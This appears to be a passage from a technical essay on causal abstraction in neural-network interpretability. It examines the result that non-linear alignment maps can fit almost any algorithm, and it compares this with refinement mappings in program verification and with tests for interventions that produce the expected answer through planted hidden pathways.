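We cannot change the four bold cells, where the source and the base are the same, because the exchange changes nothing and an invertible map returns the original hidden state. An algorithm for "and" requires the opposite of the network's output in three of these cells, so it cannot fit exactly. It could still match the other 13 cells, for an accuracy of 81%. This ceiling rises quickly with the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs there are a million pairs of base and source, and only 1,000 of them pair an input with itself. An algorithm that disagreed with the network on every input could reach 99.9%, provided that the network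 can produce all the required outputs. An exact fit requires the network to solve the task, but trained maps have scored well on networks that had not learned their task.

### The general proof

For a layer that holds some of the algorithm's variables, the proof constructs the map φ as follows:

1. Consider all the hidden states that can arrive at the layer before anyone intervenes there. There are only countably many, while the real numbers are uncountable, so φ can give each of these states a different number in every coordinate.
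2. Any single coordinate now identifies the whole hidden state. The hidden state identifies the input, and the input determines every variable of the algorithm. (A history variable can likewise record an entire run.)
3. An exchange combines coordinates from different runs. Each exchanged coordinate identifies its source, and the unused coordinates still identify the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would output.
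4. For each new combination, choose a hidden state from which the later layers give that output. It must not be one of the arriving states or one already chosen for another combination. Decoding returns this hidden state.
5. Pair up the remaining hidden states and coordinates in any way that makes φ invertible.

Step 3 requires the unused neuron. If V included both coordinates in the exclusive-or example, every exchange would replace the whole hidden state, and the network would always output the source's answer. With base 00 and source 01, it would output 1, but the output should stay at 0 because V is 0 in both runs.

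Step 4 needs many suitable hidden states. The third assumption provides one such state, where the required output is strictly more probable than any other, for example with a probability of 0.6 against 0.3 for the next most probable. The later layers are continuous functions, so a small enough change to the hidden state changes each probability by less than 0.15, and the required output remains the most probable. The first state is therefore surrounded by a region of uncountably many suitable states, of which only countably many are already in use.

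For step 5, Sutter and colleagues give a procedure that follows a chain of displaced states until it finds a free one, as we did for the hidden state 4, 2. With infinitely many inputs, some choices of φ could make such a chain endless. The theorem still holds because the leftover hidden states and the leftover coordinates are infinite sets of the same size, so they can always be paired.

If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the construction starts at the first layer and works forward. After each layer, each variable's coordinate must determine that variable's value, the unused coordinates must determine the values of all earlier variables, and the rest of the network must give the algorithm's output if there are no further interventions. The set of states arriving at a later layer includes those produced by earlier exchanges, but it is still countable because every replacement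 value comes from an input or an earlier exchange. Layers without variables need no re-encoding.

Geiger and colleagues place the theorem in a philosophical tradition of "triviality arguments", which Hilary Putnam and John Searle made famous. According to these arguments, if running a program is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because someone can pair the object's successive states with the program's. Philosophers generally expected to avoid this conclusion by requiring the pairing to preserve cause-and-effect relations. Causal abstraction already requires this, and the theorem shows that the conclusion still follows.

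Geiger and colleagues value the control that a re-encoding gives over the network's output, and they also read the proof as a method for obtaining that control. But using the method requires already knowing what the algorithm outputs in every case and which hidden states make the network produce each output. Someone who knows this could control the output just as well by writing a suitable hidden state into the network directly.

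### Maps that read the input

In the exclusive-or example, the map had to identify the input from the hidden state before it could look up the required output. A procedure that can read the network's input doesn't need that step. It can run the algorithm on the base and source inputs, make the exchange inside the algorithm, and give the network any hidden state that leads to the resulting output. For exclusive-or, it needs only two hidden states, one for each answer. Because it takes no information from the network's own hidden states, it would score 100% on any network that can produce both outputs, even if those hidden states had lost the input entirely.

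Requiring the map to be invertible for each input does not prevent this. Suppose the hidden layer holds a single bit, the final answer. A map that takes only this bit as input cannot fit the algorithm, because there is nowhere to keep the base's second bit. If the map also takes the network's input, it can flip the hidden bit whenever the second input bit is 1, so that the encoded bit always equals the first input bit. With base 01 and source 11, the source's hidden bit is 0, which the map encodes as 1. Copying this 1 to the base and decoding it flips it back to 0, the required output. The method gives the required output for all 16 pairs of base and source, even though the hidden layer does not store the first bit.

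Restricting the map's input to the hidden state excludes nothing in principle if the hidden state determines the network's input, because the map can first recover that input and then proceed as before. This seems to be the usual situation for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, gives different inputs different hidden states with probability 1 when its weights are random. The proof ignores rounding and concerns the hidden states at all positions of the text taken together.

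Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a stronger result that covers trained models and needs only the hidden state at the last position. For any two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between these hidden states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so randomly chosen weights almost surely give the two prompts different hidden states. They show that any finite number of training steps almost surely preserves this difference. The proof assumes a limited prompt length and smooth activation functions, and it does not cover deliberately chosen weights. For example, a model that represents two words by the same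 vector produces the same hidden state for prompts that differ only in those words.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models and found none among about five billion pairs of prompts. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart, well above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits also produced no collisions in the models they tested.

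They then recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm that works from left to right. At each position, it tries possible tokens (words or parts of words) until one produces the observed hidden state, then moves to the next. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in an average of 28 seconds. The algorithm needs the hidden states at every position. The last hidden state is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for using it alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also says the difficulty is in computing the answer, since a single correct answer is guaranteed to exist.

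Nikolaou and colleagues regard this as helpful for interpretability, because if a researcher fails to find some information in a hidden state, the network cannot have lost it. But it also makes finding the information weaker evidence that the network uses it, since anything that can be computed from the prompt can also be computed from a hidden state that contains the whole prompt. Hiding the input from the map may still help in practice, because the map then has to learn to recover whatever it needs from the hidden state.

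### HyperDAS

In a language model, each token has its own hidden state in each layer, so distributed alignment search requires choosing which token's hidden state to search. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to make this choice. The network receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's hidden states on a base prompt and a source prompt. It pairs tokens in the two prompts and selects a linear subspace of the hidden state to exchange between them. In the main experiments, this subspace had 128 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions.

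Sun and colleagues tested it on RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a method can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, if the base prompt asks which country Vienna is in and the source prompt mentions Paris, exchanging the country concept should change the answer to France, but exchanging the latitude concept should leave it as Austria.

The second network could detect from the hidden states that the base prompt asked for a country while the instruction named latitude, and it learned the shortcut of not intervening when the two differed. The answer then stayed at Austria, as the benchmark required, but the network had not learned to separate latitude from country. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the base prompt's hidden states from the network, starting at the word that names the requested fact. This is more effective than hiding an input usually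 is because, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* notes, each hidden state in this type of model depends only on the text up to that position. The states that remain visible therefore contain no information about the later words, unless the earlier wording makes those words predictable.

Another problem is that training allows the second network to blend several hidden states. Sun and colleagues added a penalty for pairing one source token with many base tokens, and required one-to-one pairs at test time. On one set of prompts, versions trained with three different penalty strengths all scored about 94% when blending was allowed. With no penalty, the second network copied one source token's state into most of the base prompt. With too strong a penalty, it blended all the hidden states together. Both versions failed once the pairs had to be one-to-one, so the original scores did not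 show which version was usable.

Sun and colleagues also reasoned that if a concept has a location, a researcher should read it and write it in the same place, so they built a symmetric version that encourages this. It averaged 76.9% on the benchmark, against 84.7% for the version without the constraint and 76.0% for the best earlier method. For city names of three tokens, the unconstrained version nearly always read from the last token and usually wrote to the second-to-last. Most of the advantage over the earlier method disappeared when the new method was encouraged to treat the two prompts alike, so it is doubtful that the higher score reflects a better account of where the model stores the concept.

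For any pair of prompts, the exchange is linear, so HyperDAS cannot decode a combination as an arbitrary hidden state in the way the theorem requires. But the choice of tokens and subspace can depend on the prompts in complicated ways. When Sun and colleagues removed the main connections through which the second network receives input from the language model, the score on cities fell from 82.4% to 76.1%, so most of the performance did not depend on those connections, although the step that pairs tokens still used hidden states. Their safeguards block the shortcuts they identified, but they acknowledge that false positives remain possible.

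### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem does not cover networks that violate input-injectivity, and such networks can rule out some algorithms. The hand-built network for comparing two pairs is one example. Its first hidden state records only the differences within each pair, so the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 produce the same hidden state. Now take an algorithm that stores the first input in a variable and leaves the comparisons for later. With 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base, copying this variable from 0, 0, 0, 0 should change nothing, while copying it from 1, 1, 1, 1 should make the first pair mismatch and change the output. The two sources are indistinguishable in the hidden layers, so no alignment map, however complicated, can produce both results.

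Injectivity can also fail on the hidden states created by exchanges. In the main text, Sutter and colleagues require only that different inputs give different hidden states. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof also requires the states created by exchanges to remain distinct in later layers. Ordinary runs never produce those states, so a test on real inputs cannot show that they remain distinct. Geiger and colleagues describe the assumption as the functions between layers being roughly bijective, which is closer to what the proof uses.

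Some networks cannot produce every output. Suppose the last layer reads a single activation *h* and gives the outputs A, B and C the scores *h*, 0 and −*h*. A scores highest if *h* is positive, and C does if it is negative. At 0 all three tie, so B never scores higher than both of the others. Language models could have the same problem, because they choose among far more tokens than their hidden states have dimensions, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. A network that solves the task already produces every output the task calls for, so the assumption that it can produce every output matters only when outputs tie, or when an intervention makes the algorithm give an output that it never gives in an ordinary run.

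Text and digital images satisfy the assumption of countable inputs. In theory, the network that Sutter and colleagues trained to compare pairs does not, because its input is a list of 16 real numbers. On a computer, every number has finitely many bits, so the number of possible inputs is finite. But the number of hidden states is also finite, so the proof can no longer rely on an unlimited supply of unused ones. A coordinate stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, too few to identify every prompt that a language model might receive. Giving each variable several coordinates would help, and a layer usually has many possible states. Even a layer of 16 neurons, stored in 32 bits each, has about 10¹⁵⁴. Whether enough of these states lead to each required output depends on the network.

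Even when all five assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of "extreme overfitting", because it requires perfect information about the hidden states and the network. The theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on inputs outside its training data.

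## What trained non-linear maps found in real networks

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn alignment maps from data. They used distributed alignment search and compared three kinds of map.

The identity map leaves the hidden state unchanged, and a search assigns neurons to the algorithm's variables one at a time. A linear map rotates or reflects the hidden state. A non-linear map passes it through a reversible network, which splits it into two halves and alternately adds to each half a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes this, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are. More layers or wider layers make the map more powerful.

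### The pairs task with stronger maps

The first experiment repeated the pairs task from the original study of distributed alignment search, again with 16 neurons in each of three hidden layers. The trained network's accuracy was above 99%. The three candidate algorithms were also the same. One makes both comparisons, one makes only the left comparison, and one copies the first object. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 1.28 million exchanges and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

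The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy for the two algorithms that compare pairs fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study. With a ten-layer reversible map, accuracy for these algorithms stayed close to 100% in all three layers. The linear results alone might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early and has merged them into a final answer by the third layer, but the results with reversible maps show no sign of this.

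But a high score from a reversible map is weak evidence that the third layer keeps the comparisons separate, because these maps also scored well on untrained networks. In the first layer of a network with random weights, the most powerful map exceeded 80% for the algorithm with both comparisons, where guessing gives about 50%. An untrained network cannot do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the map, which was trained on the algorithm's outputs for more than a million exchanges. As the network's training progressed, simpler maps came to match the most powerful one.

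In the original study, rotations failed on small untrained networks. This experiment also used small networks, so that reassuring result does not extend to more powerful maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the problem as widespread. Several other interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper's title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

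### The algorithm that did not fit

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. If the theorem's assumptions hold, some map fits this algorithm too, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why the search had failed to find one. The reversible map did not exceed 55% even on the 1.28 million exchanges in its training set. When they cut the training set to 1,000 exchanges, it got more than 99% of those right. The theorem's construction works like a lookup table, and a reversible network of this size can apparently memorize a thousand entries but not a million.

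They also checked whether the network had lost information about the first object. As far as they could tell, it had not, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same hidden state. But some of the differences between hidden states were tiny. The table gives the smallest distances they found, averaged over ten repetitions. Two inputs have the same relations if they agree on whether the left pair matches and on whether the right pair matches.

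| | Closest inputs with the same relations | Closest inputs with different relations |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

At the input, the distance in the right-hand column is about twice that in the left, and by the third layer it is about 45 times as large. The network has brought inputs that the task treats alike close together, so the identity of the first object remains only in differences that a map of limited power can hardly use. Earlier in training, maps partly fit this algorithm, especially in the third layer, but the fit later declined.

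### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

Interpretability researchers usually don't know which algorithm a network really uses. Sutter and colleagues got around this in a further experiment with three pairs of objects. Write *p*, *q* and *r* for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The correct output is "true" if *p* and *q* both hold or if *q* and *r* both hold. They considered two algorithms:

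- **And-Or-And** stores "*p* and *q*" and "*q* and *r*", then checks whether either is true.
- **And-Or** stores *q* and "*p* or *r*", then checks whether both are true.

The two algorithms give the same output for every input. To make a network use one of them, Sutter and colleagues fixed the map to the identity and adjusted the network's weights instead, until exchanging the values of particular neurons in the second layer had the effects predicted by that algorithm. They then froze the network and tried to fit both algorithms to it.

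With linear maps, the algorithm trained into the second layer fitted that layer perfectly, while the other algorithm reached about 75% in the And-Or-And network and about 65% in the And-Or network. With reversible maps, both algorithms fitted nearly perfectly.

This is the most direct evidence against unrestricted maps, because the wrong algorithm did about as well as the right one on exchanges not used to train the map. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because these networks had learned to keep each variable in its own neurons. That is the easiest case for a linear map, and ordinary training may not produce it.

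In networks trained only on the task, even which of the two algorithms fitted better seemed to depend on the map. Linear maps fitted And-Or better, particularly in later layers. One-layer reversible maps fitted And-Or-And almost perfectly, but they never fitted And-Or perfectly in the second layer, however wide Sutter and colleagues made them.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

The second main experiment used language models. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other person's name. Copying the variable into this prompt from one where the giver was named first should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

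Sutter and colleagues fitted this algorithm to the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, all small by current standards. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a reversible map fitted the algorithm perfectly at every size when the models had random weights. For the two smaller models, the fit was worse after full training than before any training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models point in increasingly similar directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

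An exact fit requires a network that solves the task, but this rule depends on exchanges between an input and itself. A test set can easily lack the exchanges that matter, so an untrained model can get a perfect score without contradicting the rule.

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, so Sutter and colleagues could also follow the largest model over time. It began to get the task right around step 3,000.

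| Map | Fit during the training of the 410-million model |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every step, including before training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and is near-perfect only at the end |

The dip may have occurred because, at that stage, the model was predicting words mainly by how common they are and mostly ignoring the prompt.

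### New names

In these tests, no sentence appeared in both the map's training set and its test set, but the same names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million model with entirely different names in the two sets. On the untrained model, even the reversible map no longer fitted. On the fully trained model, it still fitted perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. (The main text of their paper mentions only that the map fails on new names. The appendix shows that this happened only with the untrained model.)

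A plausible explanation is that, on the untrained model, the map had memorized which changes to the hidden state make the random weights score one particular name above another. What it memorized doesn't help with names that were not in its training data. A trained model has a general way of repeating a name from the prompt, and the map can use it for any name.

The new-name test therefore distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, which the ordinary test had failed to do. Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on the language models, so the test did not compare rival algorithms. Their evidence that a trained map can fit the wrong algorithm comes from the small networks.

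### Were the maps hard to find?

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists for a network that solves its task, so it does not predict the results on untrained networks or on unseen examples. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the learned maps worked as well as they did on unseen examples.

They conclude that a good fit means little without an assumption about how the network encodes information. The linear map followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance more closely than the reversible maps did. This inclined them to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly, but they could not formally justify the inference. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task. They advise researchers to decide case by case whether to use only linear maps.

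*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the same experiments very differently. It says that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify suitable interventions, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object and of the untrained model with new names, but it is wrong as a general description, because reversible maps fitted most of the other combinations of network and algorithm almost perfectly. All the Pythia experiments, including tuning, took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

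For the smaller Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues had to use higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate. They also tested five more versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start. One never learned the task, and another learned it but the reversible map did not fit. They attribute the poor fit mainly to poor training of the map.

On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's error stayed level between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. The search lasted about 7,800 steps, so a researcher who stopped at 6,000 would have concluded that no good map could be found. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network does not fit an algorithm.

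Geiger and colleagues expect a fit to explain little if the map is unrelated to how the network works, because the fit will then fail to predict what the network does with new inputs. This is their main argument, and it does not depend on how hard the search was. The untrained model's failure on new names supports it.

Geiger and colleagues also disagree with Sutter and colleagues about how urgent the problem is. Sutter and colleagues cite what they regard as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, in which case linear maps would miss them. Geiger and colleagues accept that this happens in some small networks, but they know of no pretrained large language model that encodes one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly.

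Two papers from 2026 build on the result without repeating the experiments. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps, on the grounds that a successful fit is weaker evidence if the map is non-linear. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel (who also worked on the original experiments) and colleagues note that perfect interchange-intervention accuracy does not establish a causal abstraction, because it checks only the final output and the algorithm's intermediate variables may still disagree with the network. They tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid on ten simulated systems with known explanations. But they built the maps for those systems by hand, so their benchmark does not test how well the measures detect a learned map that computes the algorithm itself.

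## Whether the soundness condition excludes vacuous maps

Verifiers have a lot of freedom to add variables and choose maps, but their soundness condition keeps them from proving false theorems. Interpretability researchers who allow any alignment map have similar freedom, and it makes their test vacuous. Adding the soundness condition would not be enough to fix the test, because vacuous maps do not violate the condition, and a map that meets it need not describe what a system stores. Nobody seems to have published this comparison before, so the arguments below without a named author are new and unreviewed.

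### Alignment maps already meet the condition

The soundness condition requires that, when a verifier hides the added variable, the augmented system has no new behaviors (AV1) and has not lost any (AV2).

To apply this to a network, treat the computation of one output as a run that goes from hidden state to hidden state. Then add a variable *c* that holds the coordinates that the alignment map φ gives to one layer's hidden state *h*. When the network reaches that layer,

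*c*′ = φ(*h*′).

This follows the rule for history variables, because the new value is an expression in the network's own variables and no step depends on a test of *c*. Adding *c* therefore doesn't change the network's behavior, however strange φ is.

A stricter check encodes the hidden state *h* into the coordinates, decodes it immediately, and runs the later layers on the result. Since φ is invertible, φ⁻¹(φ(*h*)) = *h*, so the output cannot change. In the exclusive-or example, the output stays the same under the lookup-table map for all 4,096 ways of filling in the required outputs. Zaghw and colleagues use the related fact that an invertible re-encoding is itself an exact transformation, so an abstraction of a network also applies to any re-encoded version of it.

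Alignment maps are invertible by definition, so interpretability already has a counterpart of the soundness condition, and the vacuous maps meet it. The condition would exclude some maps that lose information. For example, if a map kept only the second neuron and the decoder always set the first to 0, the network would answer 0 to the input 01 instead of 1.

### A sound proof about something the network does not store

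Meeting the condition is also weak evidence of what is inside a system. The algorithm that copies the first input into a variable is an example. No alignment map can fit it to the hand-built network that compares two pairs, because the network's hidden layers have lost the first input.

A verifier can easily match the network to the algorithm by treating the network as a machine that reads an input and then holds one layer at a time. The verifier adds a history variable that records all four inputs when they arrive and then never changes. The refinement mapping takes the algorithm's variable from the first entry of this record and the algorithm's other inputs from the rest. The last step also matches, because the network and the algorithm give the same output for every input. The proof is sound, and it is true that the algorithm allows the network's visible behavior, as the proof concludes.

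So an algorithm can satisfy the verifiers' condition and still fail the interchange intervention test, even when the alignment map is unrestricted. Replacing interchange interventions with this condition would weaken the test.

Verifiers don't consider this a fault, because they do not expect internal variables to describe what is inside a system. Lamport and Merz say that the style of specification they used for the memory snapshot gives little insight into what an implementation has to store. They add that whether this is a feature or a flaw depends on the purpose of the specification. It is a flaw for a researcher who wants to know what the internals are.

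### The two existence theorems side by side

The theorem that verifiers wanted and the one that worries interpretability researchers have very similar proofs, but their purposes differ in the same way.

| | Completeness proof of Lamport and Merz | Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main premise | The system implements the specification | The network and the algorithm give the same output for every input |
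| What carries the information | A constant that names the entire run | A coordinate that identifies the hidden state, and so the input |
| What the map does with it | Finds a matching run of the specification and returns the state at the same position | Finds the algorithm's values and, after an exchange, a hidden state that gives the required output |
| Conclusion | A refinement mapping exists | An alignment map exists |
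| Converse | If a mapping exists, the system implements the specification | If an exact map exists, the outputs agree |

In both proofs, the map's answers come from a description of the whole run, not from how the system works. The premise guarantees that there is always a suitable answer to look up.

The remaining assumptions differ because refinement mappings and alignment maps are used differently. A verifier's constant is outside the system, so it can identify a run even if the system's state no longer records how the run began. An alignment map can use only the hidden state, so Theorem 1 requires different inputs to give different hidden states. A refinement mapping only translates states, but an alignment map must also turn altered coordinates back into a hidden state, so Theorem 1 also requires a spare neuron in each layer and a hidden state for every output.

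The last row of the table shows why one result counts as completeness and the other as vacuity. In both cases, given the other assumptions, a map exists exactly when the main premise is true. A verifier doesn't yet know whether the premise is true, and might think a system is as likely to be faulty as correct. A faulty system has no mapping, so finding one shows that the system is correct. An interpretability researcher already knows that the outputs agree and is trying to choose between two algorithms that both produce them. If the researcher thinks the two are equally likely, learning that a map exists doesn't change that, because a map is certain to exist for each.

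Geiger and colleagues come close to treating Theorem 1 as a positive result. They compare it to "internal model principles", a series of results showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must contain a corresponding internal structure. Researchers usually present those results positively because they narrow down the kinds of agent that could show the behavior. But Geiger and colleagues point out that none of these results limits the mapping used to find the structure or specifies how the agent represents anything, and the same is true of Theorem 1.

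### Checking the intermediate steps

If matching outputs are not enough, researchers could also compare the intermediate steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes this, using tools from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that approximates what programs do to keep the analysis feasible. This approach is probably the closest anyone has come to adopting the verifiers' rules.

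They split the network and a human-readable program into the same number of components. At each stage, an abstraction function α translates the network's hidden state into the program's values, and a concretization function γ translates values back into a hidden state. An explanation is valid if four axioms hold for nearly all inputs:

1. At every stage, α applied to the network's hidden state gives the values that the program has computed by then.
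2. Each component of the program agrees with the matching component of the network when both start from the same network state, translated by α for the program.
3. If the program replaces the network's first few components and γ translates the result back, the network's output stays the same.
4. The output also stays the same if the program replaces any single component.

Palumbo and colleagues include axioms 1 and 3 because small errors in individual components can add up. They criticize interchange-intervention accuracy for not directly checking that internal representations are equivalent. They applied the axioms to two small transformers, one that does modular addition and one that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true.

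However, the axioms do not exclude lookup tables. Suppose again that every hidden state identifies its input, and take any program that divides into the right number of stages and gives the same outputs as the network. Let α identify the input from the hidden state and return the program's values at that stage. Axioms 1 and 2 then hold without error. Let γ map the program's values to the network's hidden state on some input that gives the program those values. The program's values determine its output, so the network produces the right output from that hidden state, and axioms 3 and 4 hold too.

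This construction is simpler than the proof of Theorem 1. It uses only reachable hidden states and needs no spare neurons, because the axioms never mix values from two inputs. Two rival programs can therefore both satisfy all four axioms perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms may not always be sufficient. The axioms do not require α and γ to be simple, although keeping them simple gives better evidence.

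### Where the decoder chooses the outcome

Interchange interventions mix values from two inputs, so they can produce unreachable states, where a refinement mapping does not have to be correct. According to Lamport and Merz, the original paper by Abadi and Lamport avoided explicit invariants by removing unwanted states from the specification.

In the exclusive-or example, the algorithm's prediction could fail only in the 12 unreachable combinations. No ordinary run determines the hidden state for these combinations, so whoever designs or trains the decoder can choose a state that gives the predicted output.

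A verifier might suggest adding an action to the specification that performs exchanges. The mixed states would then be reachable, and a refinement mapping would have to be correct for them too. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025), a paper on modeling systems and their security, takes a similar step by extending bisimulation, a relation under which two systems can match each other's steps, to systems that change when someone intervenes on them.

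But this suggestion is hard to apply to a network, because AV2 compares the augmented system with an original whose behavior was fixed before anyone chose an auxiliary variable. In a network, the instruction "copy V from the source" has no meaning until someone chooses φ, and a different φ makes it a different physical change to the neurons. The map therefore helps define the behavior it is supposed to explain, and there is no original exchange to check it against.

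### A condition on decoded states

One thing that does not depend on the map is the set of reachable hidden states. This suggests a soundness condition for interventions:

*After every exchange, the decoder must return a hidden state that some input produces without intervention.*

The lookup-table map fails the soundness condition. With base 01 and source 11, it decodes the combination 4, 2 as (0, 42), but no input gives the second neuron a value of 42. It fails in the same way for the other 11 mixed combinations. Two maps that seem informative pass the condition. In the hand-built network, swapping one pair's activations always gives the hidden state of some other input. The same is true of the 20-degree rotation for the "and" network.

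We can work out exactly what the condition allows in the exclusive-or example. The network has four reachable hidden states, and an invertible map cannot decode two different combinations as the same one. So the exchanges can produce at most four different combinations of coordinates. If V's coordinate takes *m* values and the unused coordinate takes *n*, the exchanges produce every pairing of them, and therefore *m* × *n* = 4. When both coordinates take two values, there are these possibilities:

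| V's coordinate holds | The unused coordinate holds | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | Second bit | 1 if the source's first bit differs from the base's second |
| Second bit | First bit | 1 if the source's second bit differs from the base's first |
| Answer | Either bit | The source's answer |
| Either bit | Answer | The base's answer |

If one coordinate takes four values and the other only one, the exchange replaces everything or nothing, so the output is again either the source's answer or the base's. The condition thus reduces the 4,096 possible tables to four.

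That is a large reduction, but the algorithm that stores the first bit still passes. It should fail, because the network has already computed the answer by this layer and compares nothing afterwards. The map that lets it pass sets the first coordinate to 1 if the two neurons differ, which recovers the first bit, and keeps the second neuron as the second coordinate. With base 01 and source 11, the exchange gives the coordinates (1, 1). Because these are equal, the decoder returns (0, 1), the ordinary hidden state for the input 11, and the output is 0, as the algorithm predicts. The output also matches the algorithm's prediction for every other combination of base and source, 16 in all. The map undoes the network's comparison when it encodes and repeats it when it decodes, as the map from the D circuit to the B circuit does.

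The condition can also forbid useful experiments. Suppose a network receives two bits that are always equal, copies each into its own neuron, and outputs the first. To find out which neuron matters, a researcher has to make the two neurons differ, but no input does that. Interventions are more useful than observation mainly because they can separate things that always occur together, and a strict rule that allows only reachable states removes much of this advantage.

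### Allowing states that are nearly reachable

For a language model, the strict rule would exclude almost every map, even a simple rotation, because an exchange between two prompts will almost never produce exactly the hidden state of a third. The obvious fix is to accept any decoded state close enough to a reachable one.

This brings back all 4,096 tables. The lookup-table map used the second neuron to keep the combinations distinct. That neuron doesn't affect the network's output, so we can make its values as small as we like. If we divide them by 100,000, we decode the combination 4, 2 as (0, 0.00042) instead of (0, 42). The nearest reachable state, (0, 0), is less than 0.001 away. We can likewise decode every other mixed combination as a point within 0.001 of (0, 0) or (1, 0), depending on the required output.

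The same change works in the general proof, which takes its decoded states from a region around one suitable hidden state. That state can come from a real input, and the region can be as small as we like. So Theorem 1 still holds if we require every decoded state to lie within a tiny distance of a reachable one, provided the network gives each required output for at least one real input.

Experimental evidence suggests that closeness is a poor guide, although it concerns a different way interventions can mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any part of a network that is inactive on natural hidden states in a given context but becomes active and affects behavior under an intervention. An exchange can then produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network does not naturally use in that context.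 Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so ordinary behavior did not change. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had depended on them.

They then tested whether distance from natural hidden states identifies these interventions. They scored each measure on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than those that worked properly.

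### Checking the later layers

Liu and Chen propose looking at what an intervention does further on in the network. Their test, called hidden-pathway contribution, has three steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record, for each possible answer, the range of activity of every neuron in the later layers.
2. Repeat the intervention, but hold each of those neurons within its usual range for the answer that the intervention produced.
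3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

If a great deal disappears, the answer depended on activity that does not occur in ordinary runs with the same answer. This is the closest published thing to a working soundness condition for interventions. It requires activity to be ordinary after the intervention, but doesn't require the hidden state at the point of intervention to be reachable.

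The test worked well when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, scoring from 0.82 to 1.00. It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activity toward similar natural examples recovered some of the loss but still scored only 0.48 on one model's pronoun task. Liu and Chen describe the case of unnatural combinations as unsolved.

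The exclusive-or example passes this test for another reason. When the lookup-table map decodes a combination as (0, 42), the last layer uses only the 0 and outputs 0, just as it does in an ordinary run with that answer. Holding its activity within the usual range changes nothing, so all 4,096 tables pass. Liu and Chen designed the test to give a score of zero when an intervention departs from normal activity only in directions that don't affect later layers, because they consider such departures harmless.

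Vacuous maps count as harmless if the question is whether the intervention activated an unused part of the network. In the exclusive-or example, the map computes the answer and writes it where the network normally stores its answer, so no unused part is involved and nothing after that point looks unusual. To detect this, a test would have to examine the map as well as the network.

Even a search restricted to linear maps can exploit the planted pathways. Liu and Chen ran one such search, distributed alignment search, on models with the easily detectable kind of planted pathway. On the pronoun task, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. The search had learned to use them because its training rewarded only the final answer.

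### The control is real

One can object that this argument discounts unreachable states too heavily. A researcher can put (0, 42) into the network, and the network will output 0. Geiger and colleagues value this control and note that it is also modular, since a researcher can set one variable without changing the others.

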